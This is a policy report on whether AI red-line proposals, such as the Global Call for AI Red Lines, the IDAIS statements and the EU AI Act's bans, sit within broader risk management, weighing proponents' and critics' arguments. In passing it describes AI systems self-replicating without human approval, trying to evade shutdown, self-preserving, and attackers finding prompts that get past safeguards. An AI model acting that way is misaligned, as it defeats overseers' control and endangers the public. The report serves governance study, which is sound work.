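# Whether AI red-line proposals place their prohibitions inside wider risk management

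## What AI red lines are and what it would mean to place them inside risk management

AI red lines are outright prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of artificial intelligence. Scientists, campaign groups and some governments propose them where they regard the harm as too grave for any benefit to justify, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or copying itself onto other computers beyond human control. Some red lines are already law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices prohibited by the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Others are only proposals, the best known of which is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to reach an international agreement, with real enforcement, by the end of 2026.

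That deadline is now weeks away. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for something broader and slower. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, and spoke about independent evaluation of powerful systems and sharing reports of serious incidents and near misses. Forbidding a few things and managing risk in general are different activities with different histories, and people disagree about whether red-line proposals have joined the two.

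### Prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the idea of a red line to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever good might come of them. For example, a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot defend a nerve gas attack by arguing that it would shorten the war. An AI red line likewise prohibits an AI behaviour or use regardless of its benefits or any safeguards. An article on the OECD's website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions".

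The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, distinguishes prohibited uses from prohibited behaviours. A prohibited use is something people must not do with an AI system, and social scoring is the standard example. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, describe it as a practice in which some governments give citizens a secret score for how well they comply with official norms. The EU bans both public and private actors from rating people over time on their social behaviour or personality when the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original conduct.

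A prohibited behaviour is something the system itself must not do, whether or not a person asked for it. The usual example is self-replication. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western AI scientists. It draws the line at an AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. This does not cover a developer whose staff approve and assist while one model builds its successor. That gap may explain why two of the organisations behind the Global Call, together with a third group, published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) in September, urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement,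 which is the use of AI to make more capable AI.

Prohibitions on how people use AI and on how AI behaves call for different enforcement. Russell and colleagues expect rules on use to work like other limits on human conduct, through penalties after a violation. Rules on behaviour look more like engineering standards for aircraft or nuclear plants, so they would also require proof before release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions in the jurisdictions it covered mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI rather than what it can do, and that about half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law. The international debate focuses more on dangerous capabilities.

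Some sources use "red line" to mean something other than a prohibition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy used the term for a capability that would be too risky under the protections the company had at the time. Anthropic promised stronger protections in response to such a capability. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a red line was a point that triggers a large response from developers or governments. A level of capability at which stricter testing or safeguards begin is better called an early-warning threshold. A developer can lawfully pass an early-warning threshold with the right safeguards in place, but cannot lawfully pass a red line at all.

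### Risk management, step by step

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines risk management as the activities that eliminate a risk or reduce its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. The paper follows ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for organisations of every kind. Aviation, medical devices and nuclear power have their own versions.

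A company that sells software for sorting job applications would start managing its risks by identifying what could go wrong. The software may have learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women, or an employer may use it for jobs it wasn't designed for. The company then assesses how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. It might feed the software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the ranking changes. Next, it reduces the risk by retraining the model, removing a misleading input or requiring a person to review each rejection. Practitioners call whatever risk remains the "residual risk", and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. If it is, the company puts the software on sale and monitors the results, because real applicants will differ from those in the test set. It then repeats the process using what it has learned.

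Textbooks order these steps differently. Ziosi and colleagues put judging whether a risk is acceptable before reducing it, which makes sense because a company repeats the two steps until it is satisfied.

The EU's AI Act requires much the same loop for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts CVs, which it permits subject to obligations. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must run a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life, remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and test the system before sale. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and the provider initially makes that judgment.

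In risk management, a company sets criteria for how much risk it will accept before it analyses anything. A red line can serve as one of these criteria, fixed in advance by somebody outside the company, that no benefit can change. Randolph and Rotenberg make a related point about impact assessments, which they think have no real consequence unless "no go" is a possible outcome. They compare environmental assessments, where "no go" is a routine outcome.

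Putting the line there has two consequences. First, somebody must do the identifying and testing needed to find out whether a given system is over the line. This is hard because the usual definitions are loose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* picks out "meaningful uplift" to makers of biological weapons as a phrase that describes a real worry but is too vague for an enforcer to measure. Tightening the wording has its own drawback, and one researcher in the interview study complained that the more concrete a line becomes, the further it drifts from the danger that prompted it. Second, the risk management loop has to keep running for systems that are clearly permitted, because they still have risks.

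### The dispute, and two kinds of duty

Critics object that a red line makes everything short of it look acceptable. Proponents reply that the line is one of several safeguards, and that ordinary risk management provides the others.

(A third party to the argument would start from a continuing duty to reduce risk at every level and treat the prohibition as its outer limit.)

Proponents can point to passages where they acknowledge that red lines are not enough. Russell and colleagues write that their lines are not an exhaustive account of undesirable behaviour, and the article on the OECD's site says that red lines are "not a complete solution". Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, wants them as the "minimum common denominator for accountability", which implies that other measures will be added. But acknowledging that other rules are necessary does not create them,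 so the strength of this reply depends on what the documents require of people whose systems are allowed.

A duty that guards a red line is different from a duty below it. If a developer must test each new model to see whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon, that duty guards a line, since the test exists because giving such help is prohibited. If the company with the CV software must find and reduce bias in its rankings, that duty is below the line. It reduces harm from a permitted system, however far that system is from any red line, and doesn't serve to enforce a prohibition.

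We can tell them apart by asking whether each would still be useful if crossing the line were impossible. If no model could help with a biological weapon, testing for that ability would be pointless, but the hiring company's duty would be just as useful as before.

The objection concerns risks that fall short of a red line, so only duties that apply below the line can answer it. A text may contain registration, audits, evaluations and a burden of proof on developers, and so look like a whole system of risk management, even though every one of those measures serves the prohibition. The Beijing scientists, for instance, want developers to demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting later in 2024, would have them demonstrate it to their national authorities. These are serious demands, but they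 do not help an applicant whom biased software has turned down.

Russell and colleagues think a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They list "no discriminatory actions" among their candidates but admit that it fits these criteria badly, because protected categories vary by country and setting. Like discrimination, much everyday harm comes in degrees and depends on context, so it is better suited to risk management than to an absolute ban.

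Some duties can both guard a red line and manage risks below it. Incident reporting guards a line if developers must report only near-breaches, and manages risks below it if they must report any serious harm. Safeguards on a model that a company has decided to release are harder to classify, because they may both prevent a forbidden outcome and make a permitted product less dangerous. Much of what AI companies promise is of this sort. In such cases, it makes sense to check which harms the duty covers and whether it lapses once the prohibited outcome is no longer possible.

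### Four questions for each document

Four questions test whether a given red line really sits inside risk management:

1. Do the drafters ask for duties on conduct short of the line?
2. Do those duties cover the same systems and harms as the line?
3. Do they bind a named party, from a date?
4. Has anyone checked, ordered, fined or changed conduct as a result?

A text with only guarding duties fails at the start because it prohibits nothing. The question about systems and harms is needed because a document can contain a prohibition and an unrelated duty. For example, a treaty could ban self-replicating AI in one chapter and require bias checks on hiring software in another. It would have a red line and duties on permitted systems, but a model just short of self-replication would face no obligations. The critics' complaint would then hold for the systems that most worried the drafters.

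The EU's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, but its duty to manage risk in permitted hiring software does not yet bind anyone. The duties on hiring software were due to start in August 2026, until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

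The last question is the most demanding, and for recent texts a "no" may only mean that little time has passed. A fine is the clearest evidence, but a regulator's request for documents would also count, as would a company delaying a product because of a promise it had made. David Manheim, writing on the forum LessWrong, calls red lines great "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and the same condition applies to the duties underneath them.

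This report relies mainly on five sets of documents. The IDAIS scientists have issued statements from Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024) and Shanghai (2025), and the Beijing statement of March 2024 contains the list of red lines. The Global Call, dated 22 September 2025, is a short appeal that asks governments to agree on red lines and leaves their content to later negotiation. Company safety frameworks are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released their first versions in 2023 and 2024, and sixteen developers committed to the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some practices and sets obligations for high-risk systems and, separately, for the most capable general-purpose models. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards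 committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, is non-binding guidance, although some of the country's other AI rules already work as prohibitions.

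## The case that red lines are one part of a larger safety system

Most of the people who campaign for red lines also work on other AI rules. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, runs the Global Call with The Future Society, a policy organisation. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* lists red lines as one of three areas of work. The organisation also promotes cross-border systems for reporting AI incidents and helps governments write rules for powerful AI. According to The Living Library, an OECD expert group also listed red lines among ten policy priorities, alongside clearer liability rules and adequate risk management. The campaigners can therefore fairly say that they never proposed a ban by itself.

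Proponents clearly intend red lines to be part of wider risk management, but judging whether a red line would lead to it requires examining their arguments for linking the two.

### Bans for some harms, management for the rest

Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) makes the clearest case for using bans alongside risk management. It argues that developers can reduce some harms through better design or oversight, but that "no safeguard is sufficient" when the harm comes from what a system is for. It concludes that governments should manage the harms that safeguards can reduce and ban systems whose purpose is harmful.

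Social scoring shows why this is plausible. Audits could make a scoring system less biased, and better data could make it more accurate, but the government would still be ranking its citizens by obedience, probably more effectively. Global Partners Digital puts biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people in the same class. It bases the list on human rights law, which already requires states to restrict practices that nobody can show to be necessary, proportionate and lawful.

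On this reasoning, many matters still need other rules. A former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A rule that simple cannot determine, for example, how often an employer should audit its CV-sorting software.

The argument works less well for things AI systems might do unprompted. No company sells a model to copy itself onto other people's servers. If a model did so, that would be a malfunction, and engineers deal with malfunctions through safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares red lines on behaviour to the measures that stop nuclear meltdowns, and regulators do license reactors that could in principle melt down. In this case, proponents forbid the act of self-copying,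 and a developer may release a model after showing that it will not copy itself. But somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough, which is a judgment about acceptable risk. CeSIA's November 2025 research agenda cites civil aviation, where regulators limit catastrophic system failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and calls for at least that standard for threats to humanity's existence.

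Deciding which harms belong on which side also takes judgment. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments, says the limit of acceptable risk depends on what a society is willing to accept. CeSIA's agenda acknowledges that some red lines could do more harm than good. OpenAI hesitated to release its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and the agenda concludes that caution was reasonable at the time but that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

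A more serious problem is that the argument leaves nobody responsible for managing risks that fall short of a red line. Global Partners Digital asks governments to commit to red lines and fund the monitoring to enforce them. It wants the organisers of the UN dialogue to write red lines into the official outcomes, the UN's scientific panel to gather evidence that would inform them, and companies to build them into their products. All of these requests concern the red lines themselves. The organisation could reply that duties covering lesser risks already exist, because it regards human rights law as binding on companies as well as states, and a right to equality does protect a job applicant. But human rights treaties reach companies mainly through national law, so the applicant's protection depends on the law where they live.

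Niki Iliadis, who directs The Future Society's work on global governance, said at the Global Call's launch that companies' own policies "fall short for real enforcement", The Verge reported. She wanted an independent global institution "with teeth", but she described its job as defining, monitoring and enforcing the red lines.

Proponents come closest to proposing duties on permitted AI systems in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), an account of a private discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025. The ideas in it had notable support but not full consensus. Participants wanted developers to assess, before release, how child-facing systems affect children's rights. They also wanted laws requiring continued monitoring of widely used systems, including periodic outside checks, because harm from long use builds up slowly and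 tests before release miss it. Even if developers had made it impossible for a chatbot to encourage self-harm, monitoring could show a regulator whether it was stunting children's education. The participants also wanted anyone materially affected by an AI-influenced decision to be able to challenge it. They listed this as a red line, but it is a duty on permitted systems, and one that the rejected job applicant could use.

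For the most catastrophic risks, the same experts instead recommended measures meant to stop the forbidden outcome. For loss of control, they suggested holding companies to their existing safety policies, requiring disclosure of very large computing workloads, monitoring models' written reasoning, and setting early-warning thresholds that would trigger stricter limits. For chemical and biological weapons, they wanted to extend existing treaties to AI and help developers build better filters.

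Under one proposal, governments would set acceptable levels of risk, licensed private organisations would audit companies' models against them, and a company that failed an audit could lose its licence to operate. This could create duties at risk levels well below any red line, but only for the most advanced models.

### Starting where governments can agree

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, has a different reason for starting with prohibitions. In remarks reproduced in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), he said that nations that cannot agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do". Governments disagree about privacy, copyright, jobs and how much to regulate. But an engineered pandemic would cross borders, so even rivals have a reason to prevent one. Once they have agreed on the worst cases, they can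 add to the agreement.

The OECD.AI article, which condenses a three-part series by The Future Society, makes the same case at greater length, presenting red lines as groundwork for shared technical standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. Daniel Faggella's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* summarises his interview with Stuart Russell, who also suggested that international coordination might begin with principles everyone accepts before turning to harder questions.

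History gives this argument some support. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, then revised it repeatedly to add substances and bring deadlines forward, though these changes were mostly further prohibitions. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to a ban supported by risk management, but there the two came separately. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers ordinary power stations, followed only in 1994, after the Chernobyl accident had shown governments why they needed it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but governments still have not set up a body to check compliance.

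The worst cases may also not be the easiest to agree on. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, governments negotiating a treaty today on the risks identified in London would struggle to find national practice to build on where the potential harm is greatest. This may not reflect disagreement, since a country where nobody builds advanced models has little reason to legislate about them. But the experts in London did expect resistance. They thought that red lines on loss of control would need cooperation between the United States and China, and that the military value of chemical and biological weapons would discourage restraint.

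They broadly agreed on a more gradual route, in which governments would write red-line safeguards into public purchasing, financing and industry-specific rules, and coordinate their existing consumer and data protection laws. The international prohibition would then grow out of ordinary regulation, roughly the reverse of Segerie's sequence.

Even if Segerie's sequence worked, the first agreement would contain little about permitted systems. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps civil society organisations use AI, said supporters want a treaty with a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent oversight body. Anything further would depend on governments negotiating again.

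### The lowest common denominator

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Global Partners Digital uses the phrase "minimum common denominator", and the OECD.AI article uses "minimum baseline".

Describing red lines as a minimum helps their proponents in one respect, because a country that signs up can still do more and the campaign does not have to settle disputes over bias or copyright first.

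In diplomacy, though, a lowest common denominator usually means whatever the most reluctant government will sign. Proponents worry about this themselves. Several of the experts in London preferred to apply the existing weapons conventions to AI rather than negotiate new treaties that might be weaker. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the OECD.AI article's own argument that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, since that may differ from what every government will accept.

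Global Partners Digital's wording is less vulnerable because it refers to the minimum that governments and companies should be accountable for, rather than the most that states will agree to. But a minimum gives nobody a reason to build the rest of the safety system, since a government could sign one, do nothing further, and still keep its commitment.

### Making developers prove it

Russell's argument from the burden of proof is the most ambitious that proponents make, because he tries to show that a prohibition would itself force companies to manage risk. His fullest version, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), was given to a US Senate forum in December 2023. It begins with the rule that regulators apply to medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, which is that the maker must show a product is safe before selling it. Russell wants the same rule for AI, but accepts that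 "safe" is too vague to prove. *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024) explains that what counts as safe varies with context and culture.

He therefore replaces the general requirement with a short list of obviously unsafe behaviours that can be defined reasonably clearly. His Senate list included self-replication, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. Before release, a developer would have to prove that its system would do none of these things. Regulators would immediately remove any system that did one of them, and might fine the company.

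According to the OECD.AI article, today's developers "probably" cannot give such a proof for large language models. They cannot reliably trace why a model produces a particular output. They also train models to imitate people, and people lie, break into things and try to preserve themselves.

More testing would not provide a high-confidence guarantee. If a developer ran 10,000 representative trials and saw no violation, it could claim with 95% confidence, by the usual statistical rule, that the failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. To show a rate below one in a billion in the same way, it would need about three billion trials without a failure. The trials also would not represent real use, because attackers deliberately search for the rare prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A developer required to give a high-confidence guarantee would have to understand how the system works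 or build a different kind of system. Russell told the Senate that an important side-effect of the rules would be more research into predictable and controllable AI.

Companies object that they cannot meet such a standard, and that China will win if governments insist on it. Russell answers with a story about an aviation industry that bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and the breeders then lobby Congress and get the regulations scrapped. He argues that AI companies chose a technology that nobody can give guarantees about, and that the public shouldn't have to bear the consequences.

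The obligation to prove that a model will not replicate itself exists to enforce the red line, since nobody would need the proof if self-replication were impossible. But what a developer learns in producing the proof could be useful much more widely. A company that could trace why its model tries to evade shutdown might use the same methods to find out why it invents legal cases. It would have no duty to do so, however, and Russell doesn't claim that it would. He called the lines "necessary but not sufficient", and treated biased decisions, disinformation and manipulation by social media as present harms, several of which need their own legislation.

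How much developers learn also depends on how they comply. Russell and his co-authors acknowledged in their World Economic Forum article that a red line improves safety engineering only if compliance is "non-trivial", well beyond simple filters on a model's output. Even a serious safeguard can teach a developer very little. For example, a company might prevent self-replication by running a model on computers with no outside connection. A regulator might well accept this sensible precaution, but the company would know no more about the model than before.

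Regulators would also have to choose how strict to be. If they demanded proof that nobody can yet provide, companies could not release large language models, and there would be no such models to manage. If they accepted the tests and filters that companies already have, little would change. Russell's argument works best with a standard that developers can reach, but only by understanding their systems much better. He hopes that different designs, such as programs built from parts that engineers understand, will make this possible. In 2024, however, he said these were not ready to replace products like ChatGPT.

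Putting the burden of proof on developers also fits poorly with starting where governments agree. The United States and China have both accepted that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That rule concerns who gives the order, so governments can follow it without any developer proving anything about a model. A ban on self-replication would require far more of developers, and governments have found it harder to agree on.

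## The case that only the prohibition will have force

The rule that humans must control nuclear weapons required very little change from the United States and China, since neither government had proposed letting a machine control them. Critics expect that governments will likewise adopt the red lines that require the least change, and that duties on permitted systems will stay weak or never be imposed.

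That prediction combines four claims. The first is that campaigning for bans uses up effort that other rules need. The second is that bans are cheap, while duties cost money and attract lobbying. The third is that officials and companies treat whatever the law does not ban as approved. The fourth is that sorting AI into risk tiers makes a political choice look like a technical finding. Each claim could be true without the others, and each calls for a different reply.

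Hardly any of this criticism is about the IDAIS statements or the Global Call. Most of it comes from legal scholars' work on the EU AI Act, and other writers direct it at AI safety as a whole. Chen's *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, for example, warns that the safety agenda "risks building a techno-bureaucracy" that never questions how companies take people's data. Press criticism of the Global Call was mostly about vagueness. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* complained that the call left governments to choose the lines and offered little that was concrete beyond a list of prohibitions and the means of enforcing them. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* had nearly the opposite worry, that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work.

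So the objection applies to the red-line statements mainly by analogy with the AI Act. The Act is a hard test of the critics' claim, because it has a layer of duties beneath its bans and the statements have much less. If only the bans have force even in the EU, a short international declaration is unlikely to give force to anything beyond its prohibitions.

### Attention spent on bans

The general complaint is that dramatic risks distract from ordinary ones. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* argues that regulators should focus on wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. The complaint counts against a red line on self-replication, but not against one on social scoring or mass surveillance, which are the same kind of harm as those the article lists.

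Military AI provides a closer example. Diplomats have debated limits on fully autonomous weapons for more than a decade, while armed forces have adopted decision-support systems that sift intelligence or suggest targets and leave the final decision to a person. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) calls these systems "understudied, under-addressed and unregulated" and says they have prompted much less international debate.

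Anthropic drew two red lines with the US Department of Defense, refusing to let it use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The department already used the models in classified work such as operational planning. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (Opinio Juris, 2026) applies the critics' complaint to these red lines, objecting that the dispute set "the bar problematically low" because language models should probably be nowhere near targeting decisions.

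Neither article shows that the campaign against autonomous weapons caused the neglect of decision support. Rallying people against a system is harder when a human officer signs off on each strike, and that would be true even without a campaign to ban autonomous weapons.

The history of the AI Act gives both sides something. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter written with Karen Yeung, recounts how the European Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed duties for high-risk systems and no category of banned ones. The bans appeared in the 2021 draft, and the duties stayed, so adding prohibitions did not push the other rules out. (Both scholars saw the process from inside. Yeung sat on the expert group that advised the Commission, and Smuha coordinated it.)

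The later negotiations fit the critics' account better. Police use of live facial recognition became a "lightning-rod for controversy", and the European Parliament tried and failed to make the ban on it unconditional. During the same negotiations, Parliament accepted a clause that lets the provider of a listed high-risk system avoid the duties on such systems by deciding that its product poses no significant risk. Nobody can say whether Parliament would have resisted the clause if it had cared less about facial recognition.

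Proponents reply that the same people work on both kinds of rule, as The Future Society does with red lines and incident reporting. Governments also seem able to handle several kinds of rule at once. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

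The critics' case would be much stronger if they could point to a duty that governments or campaigners stopped pursuing after taking up red lines. A statement that contains only bans is weaker evidence, because its signatories may be asking for other risk management measures elsewhere.

### Cheap bans and expensive duties

Few companies sell social scoring systems, so a legislature that bans them gets credit for toughness and meets almost no opposition. But many companies sell hiring software, and a duty to test it for bias costs each of them money and gives them a reason to lobby against it.

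Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found bans of this kind in the Commission's first proposal. To illustrate its two prohibitions on manipulation, the Commission described an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, and a talking doll that encourages a child to take dangerous dares. They thought these examples "border on the fantastical". The draft bans applied only where there was an intention to distort someone's behaviour and likely physical or psychological harm to an individual. Software that wore people down gradually could fall outside them, and existing consumer law already covered much of what remained. They wrote that a cynic might conclude that the Commission cared more about the bans' "rhetorical value" than their effect.

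In the final Act, lawmakers widened these bans to cover systems that distort behaviour, whatever their maker intended, and social scoring by private companies as well as public authorities.

The duties beneath the bans mostly became weaker. An early leaked version of the proposal would have required that the people overseeing a high-risk system could reject its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences", but the published version left such arrangements largely to the organisation using the system. The 2021 draft set the same maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover or €30 million, for a banned practice and for training a high-risk system on poor data. Article 99 of the final Act raised the maximum for a banned practice to 7% or €35 million and lowered the maximum for poor data to 3% or €15 million. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which Raposo (2026), in *A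 Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still considers too demanding.

Duties are weak in the middle powers too. Only 22% of the provisions in the mapping are in binding law, and outside the EU none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. The 22% covers prohibitions as well as duties, so it cannot show that bans are more likely than duties to become binding.

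Proponents can answer that companies and armies fight red lines because red lines would stop them from doing things they want to do. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that members of the Commission's expert group described industry pressure that led the group to drop the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. A leaked version of the White Paper included a moratorium on facial recognition, but the final version did not. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's two red lines on 27 February 2026.

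This reply is right about bans in general, but critics can still make a narrower claim that is harder to answer. Opponents removed, rejected or wrote many exceptions into the bans that would have required sacrifices, so the bans that survive may still be those that require little sacrifice.

We therefore learn little from counting prohibitions. A ban has force if it makes somebody withdraw a product or abandon a plan, and a duty has force if a regulator orders changes under it. The critics' claim would fail if regulators used the duties as readily as the bans, and would gain support if lawmakers kept delaying or softening the duties while leaving the bans alone.

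Manheim thinks even the prohibitions lack force. He complains that people keep spelling out red lines, "And then they happen", and nobody reacts. If he is right, the critics overestimate how much force bans have.

### Treating "not banned" as "approved"

The AI Act bans emotion recognition systems, which infer feelings from faces or voices, in workplaces and schools. Smuha and Yeung object that the Act is "thus permitting their use in other domains". They also say that systems outside all the Act's risk tiers are "effectively branded as 'no risk'".

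Smuha and Yeung's first example, a shop that reads its customers' faces, is weaker than it sounds. The Act does not endorse this, since it lists emotion recognition as high-risk and requires its users to inform the people they scan. The worry about unlisted systems is more serious, because the Act adds no duties for them. Other laws still apply, though, and Smuha and Yeung themselves expect data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to matter more as AI spreads.

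A ban with exceptions can encourage the thing it restricts, as the example of facial recognition shows. The draft Act let police use live identification for certain purposes, such as finding a missing child. To do that, they need cameras and software already in place, which they could later use for other purposes. The draft ban also did not cover identification after the event, so police could still identify people from recordings of a protest. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that many people thought the draft made mass surveillance legitimate.

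Their other argument is legal. The AI Act is a law about the EU's single market, and where such a law fully harmonises a field, national governments may not add stricter rules. The draft covered the sale of all AI systems but placed duties on only a few. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of ordinary AI products would have needed the Commission's approval, and France might have had to give up some of its rules on transparency in government algorithms. They called this a "cliff edge" between systems with rules and systems with practically none. Smuha and Yeung think that gaps in the final Act are likewise "in principle not addressable through national legislation". If so, national governments have little room to ban systems that the Act does not.

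The final Act still lets member states restrict remote biometric identification more tightly and keep or pass laws that protect workers better. More importantly, the cliff edge comes from harmonising the market, so an Act with duties and no prohibitions would have produced it too. A treaty on red lines can avoid this effect by setting a minimum and leaving governments free to go further, so this part of the criticism does not apply to the Global Call.

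Only a claim about psychology carries over, the familiar worry that people will treat a minimum standard as a target. The opposite is also plausible. Imagining the Digital Future's *Resilience Requires Clear Limits, Enforceable Governance Frameworks* argues that societies come to accept harmful practices as normal when they lack clear limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as forerunners of AI red lines. Those treaties did not make every other weapon acceptable, because the general laws of war still applied.

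There is little direct evidence either way. The most useful evidence would be a company defending a harmful product on the ground that the law does not ban it, or an official declining to act for that reason. Experiments on trust offer weak, indirect evidence. A study in Japan found that people were more inclined to trust a nursing-care plan made with AI if they were told a human remained involved. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, worry that such an assurance could increase trust even if the human had little influence on the result. But the participants were explicitly reassured, which is different from noticing that a product is missing from a list of bans.

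### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Laux and colleagues are mainly concerned with the word "acceptable". The Commission's 2021 draft prohibited AI with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and presented the result as trustworthy AI. They think this confuses acceptable risk with trustworthiness. People and institutions earn trust over time, by explaining themselves and answering for mistakes, so nobody can certify a system as permanently trustworthy before it goes on sale. They also call the sharp division between acceptable and unacceptable risk "unfounded".

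They also object to who makes the judgment. Under the draft it was mostly the developer, and the list of defined roles did not include the person the system makes decisions about. In the hiring example, the company selling the software judges how much bias may remain, though the job applicant is the one affected. Smuha and Yeung make the same objection to the final Act.

They add that risks to rights differ from the risks that product-safety law was built for. An inspector can measure a chemical in a toy, but whether an intrusion on someone's privacy is justified depends on the circumstances, and lawyers argue about it in court. Under the Act, European standards bodies do much of the work of turning rights into checkable requirements. Large companies have traditionally dominated their committees, most of the experts are engineers, and the public usually has to pay to read the finished standards.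 A company that follows an officially recognised standard is then legally presumed to have complied.

The choice about whose harm counts is clearest in the Act's exclusions. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, and that exclusion was not based on an assessment that found the risks of those systems to be low.

Smuha and Yeung also doubt that companies judge their own products well. They cite a two-year comparison in which toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. Recall numbers also depend on how hard regulators look, so the true difference in safety may be smaller. Outside certifiers can fail too. About 40,000 women in France received breast implants filled with industrial silicone after a German certifier approved the manufacturer's quality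 system without being required to inspect the implants.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a kinder interpretation. Most people cannot examine an AI system themselves, so risk tiers and safety marks divide the work of checking between companies and the regulators who supervise them. This arrangement is sensible if regulators do supervise, but Smuha and Yeung doubt that they do, because authorities generally step in only after they have reason to suspect a problem.

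Defenders of red lines have a better reply, because the list of bans is the most openly political part of the Act. Elected lawmakers argued over it in public. IAPP's *Will the EU AI Act work?* explains that the Commission cannot be given the power to rewrite the list, since EU law reserves such important choices for the legislature. The charge of disguising politics as expertise therefore applies mostly to the tiers below the bans and the judgments companies make within them. Removing the red lines would not fix that problem. Giving affected people a say in what counts as acceptable would help, as would a regulator willing to overrule a company's own assessment. Even one such ruling by a regulator would be good evidence against the critics.

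## The case for reducing risk at every level below the limit

Campaigners for red lines and their critics both start from the prohibition and disagree about whether other rules will follow it. A third view starts from a general duty, under which anyone who creates a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The prohibition marks the level of risk above which no benefit justifies continuing the activity. On this view, a limit is safe only if the duty applies to every risk below it.

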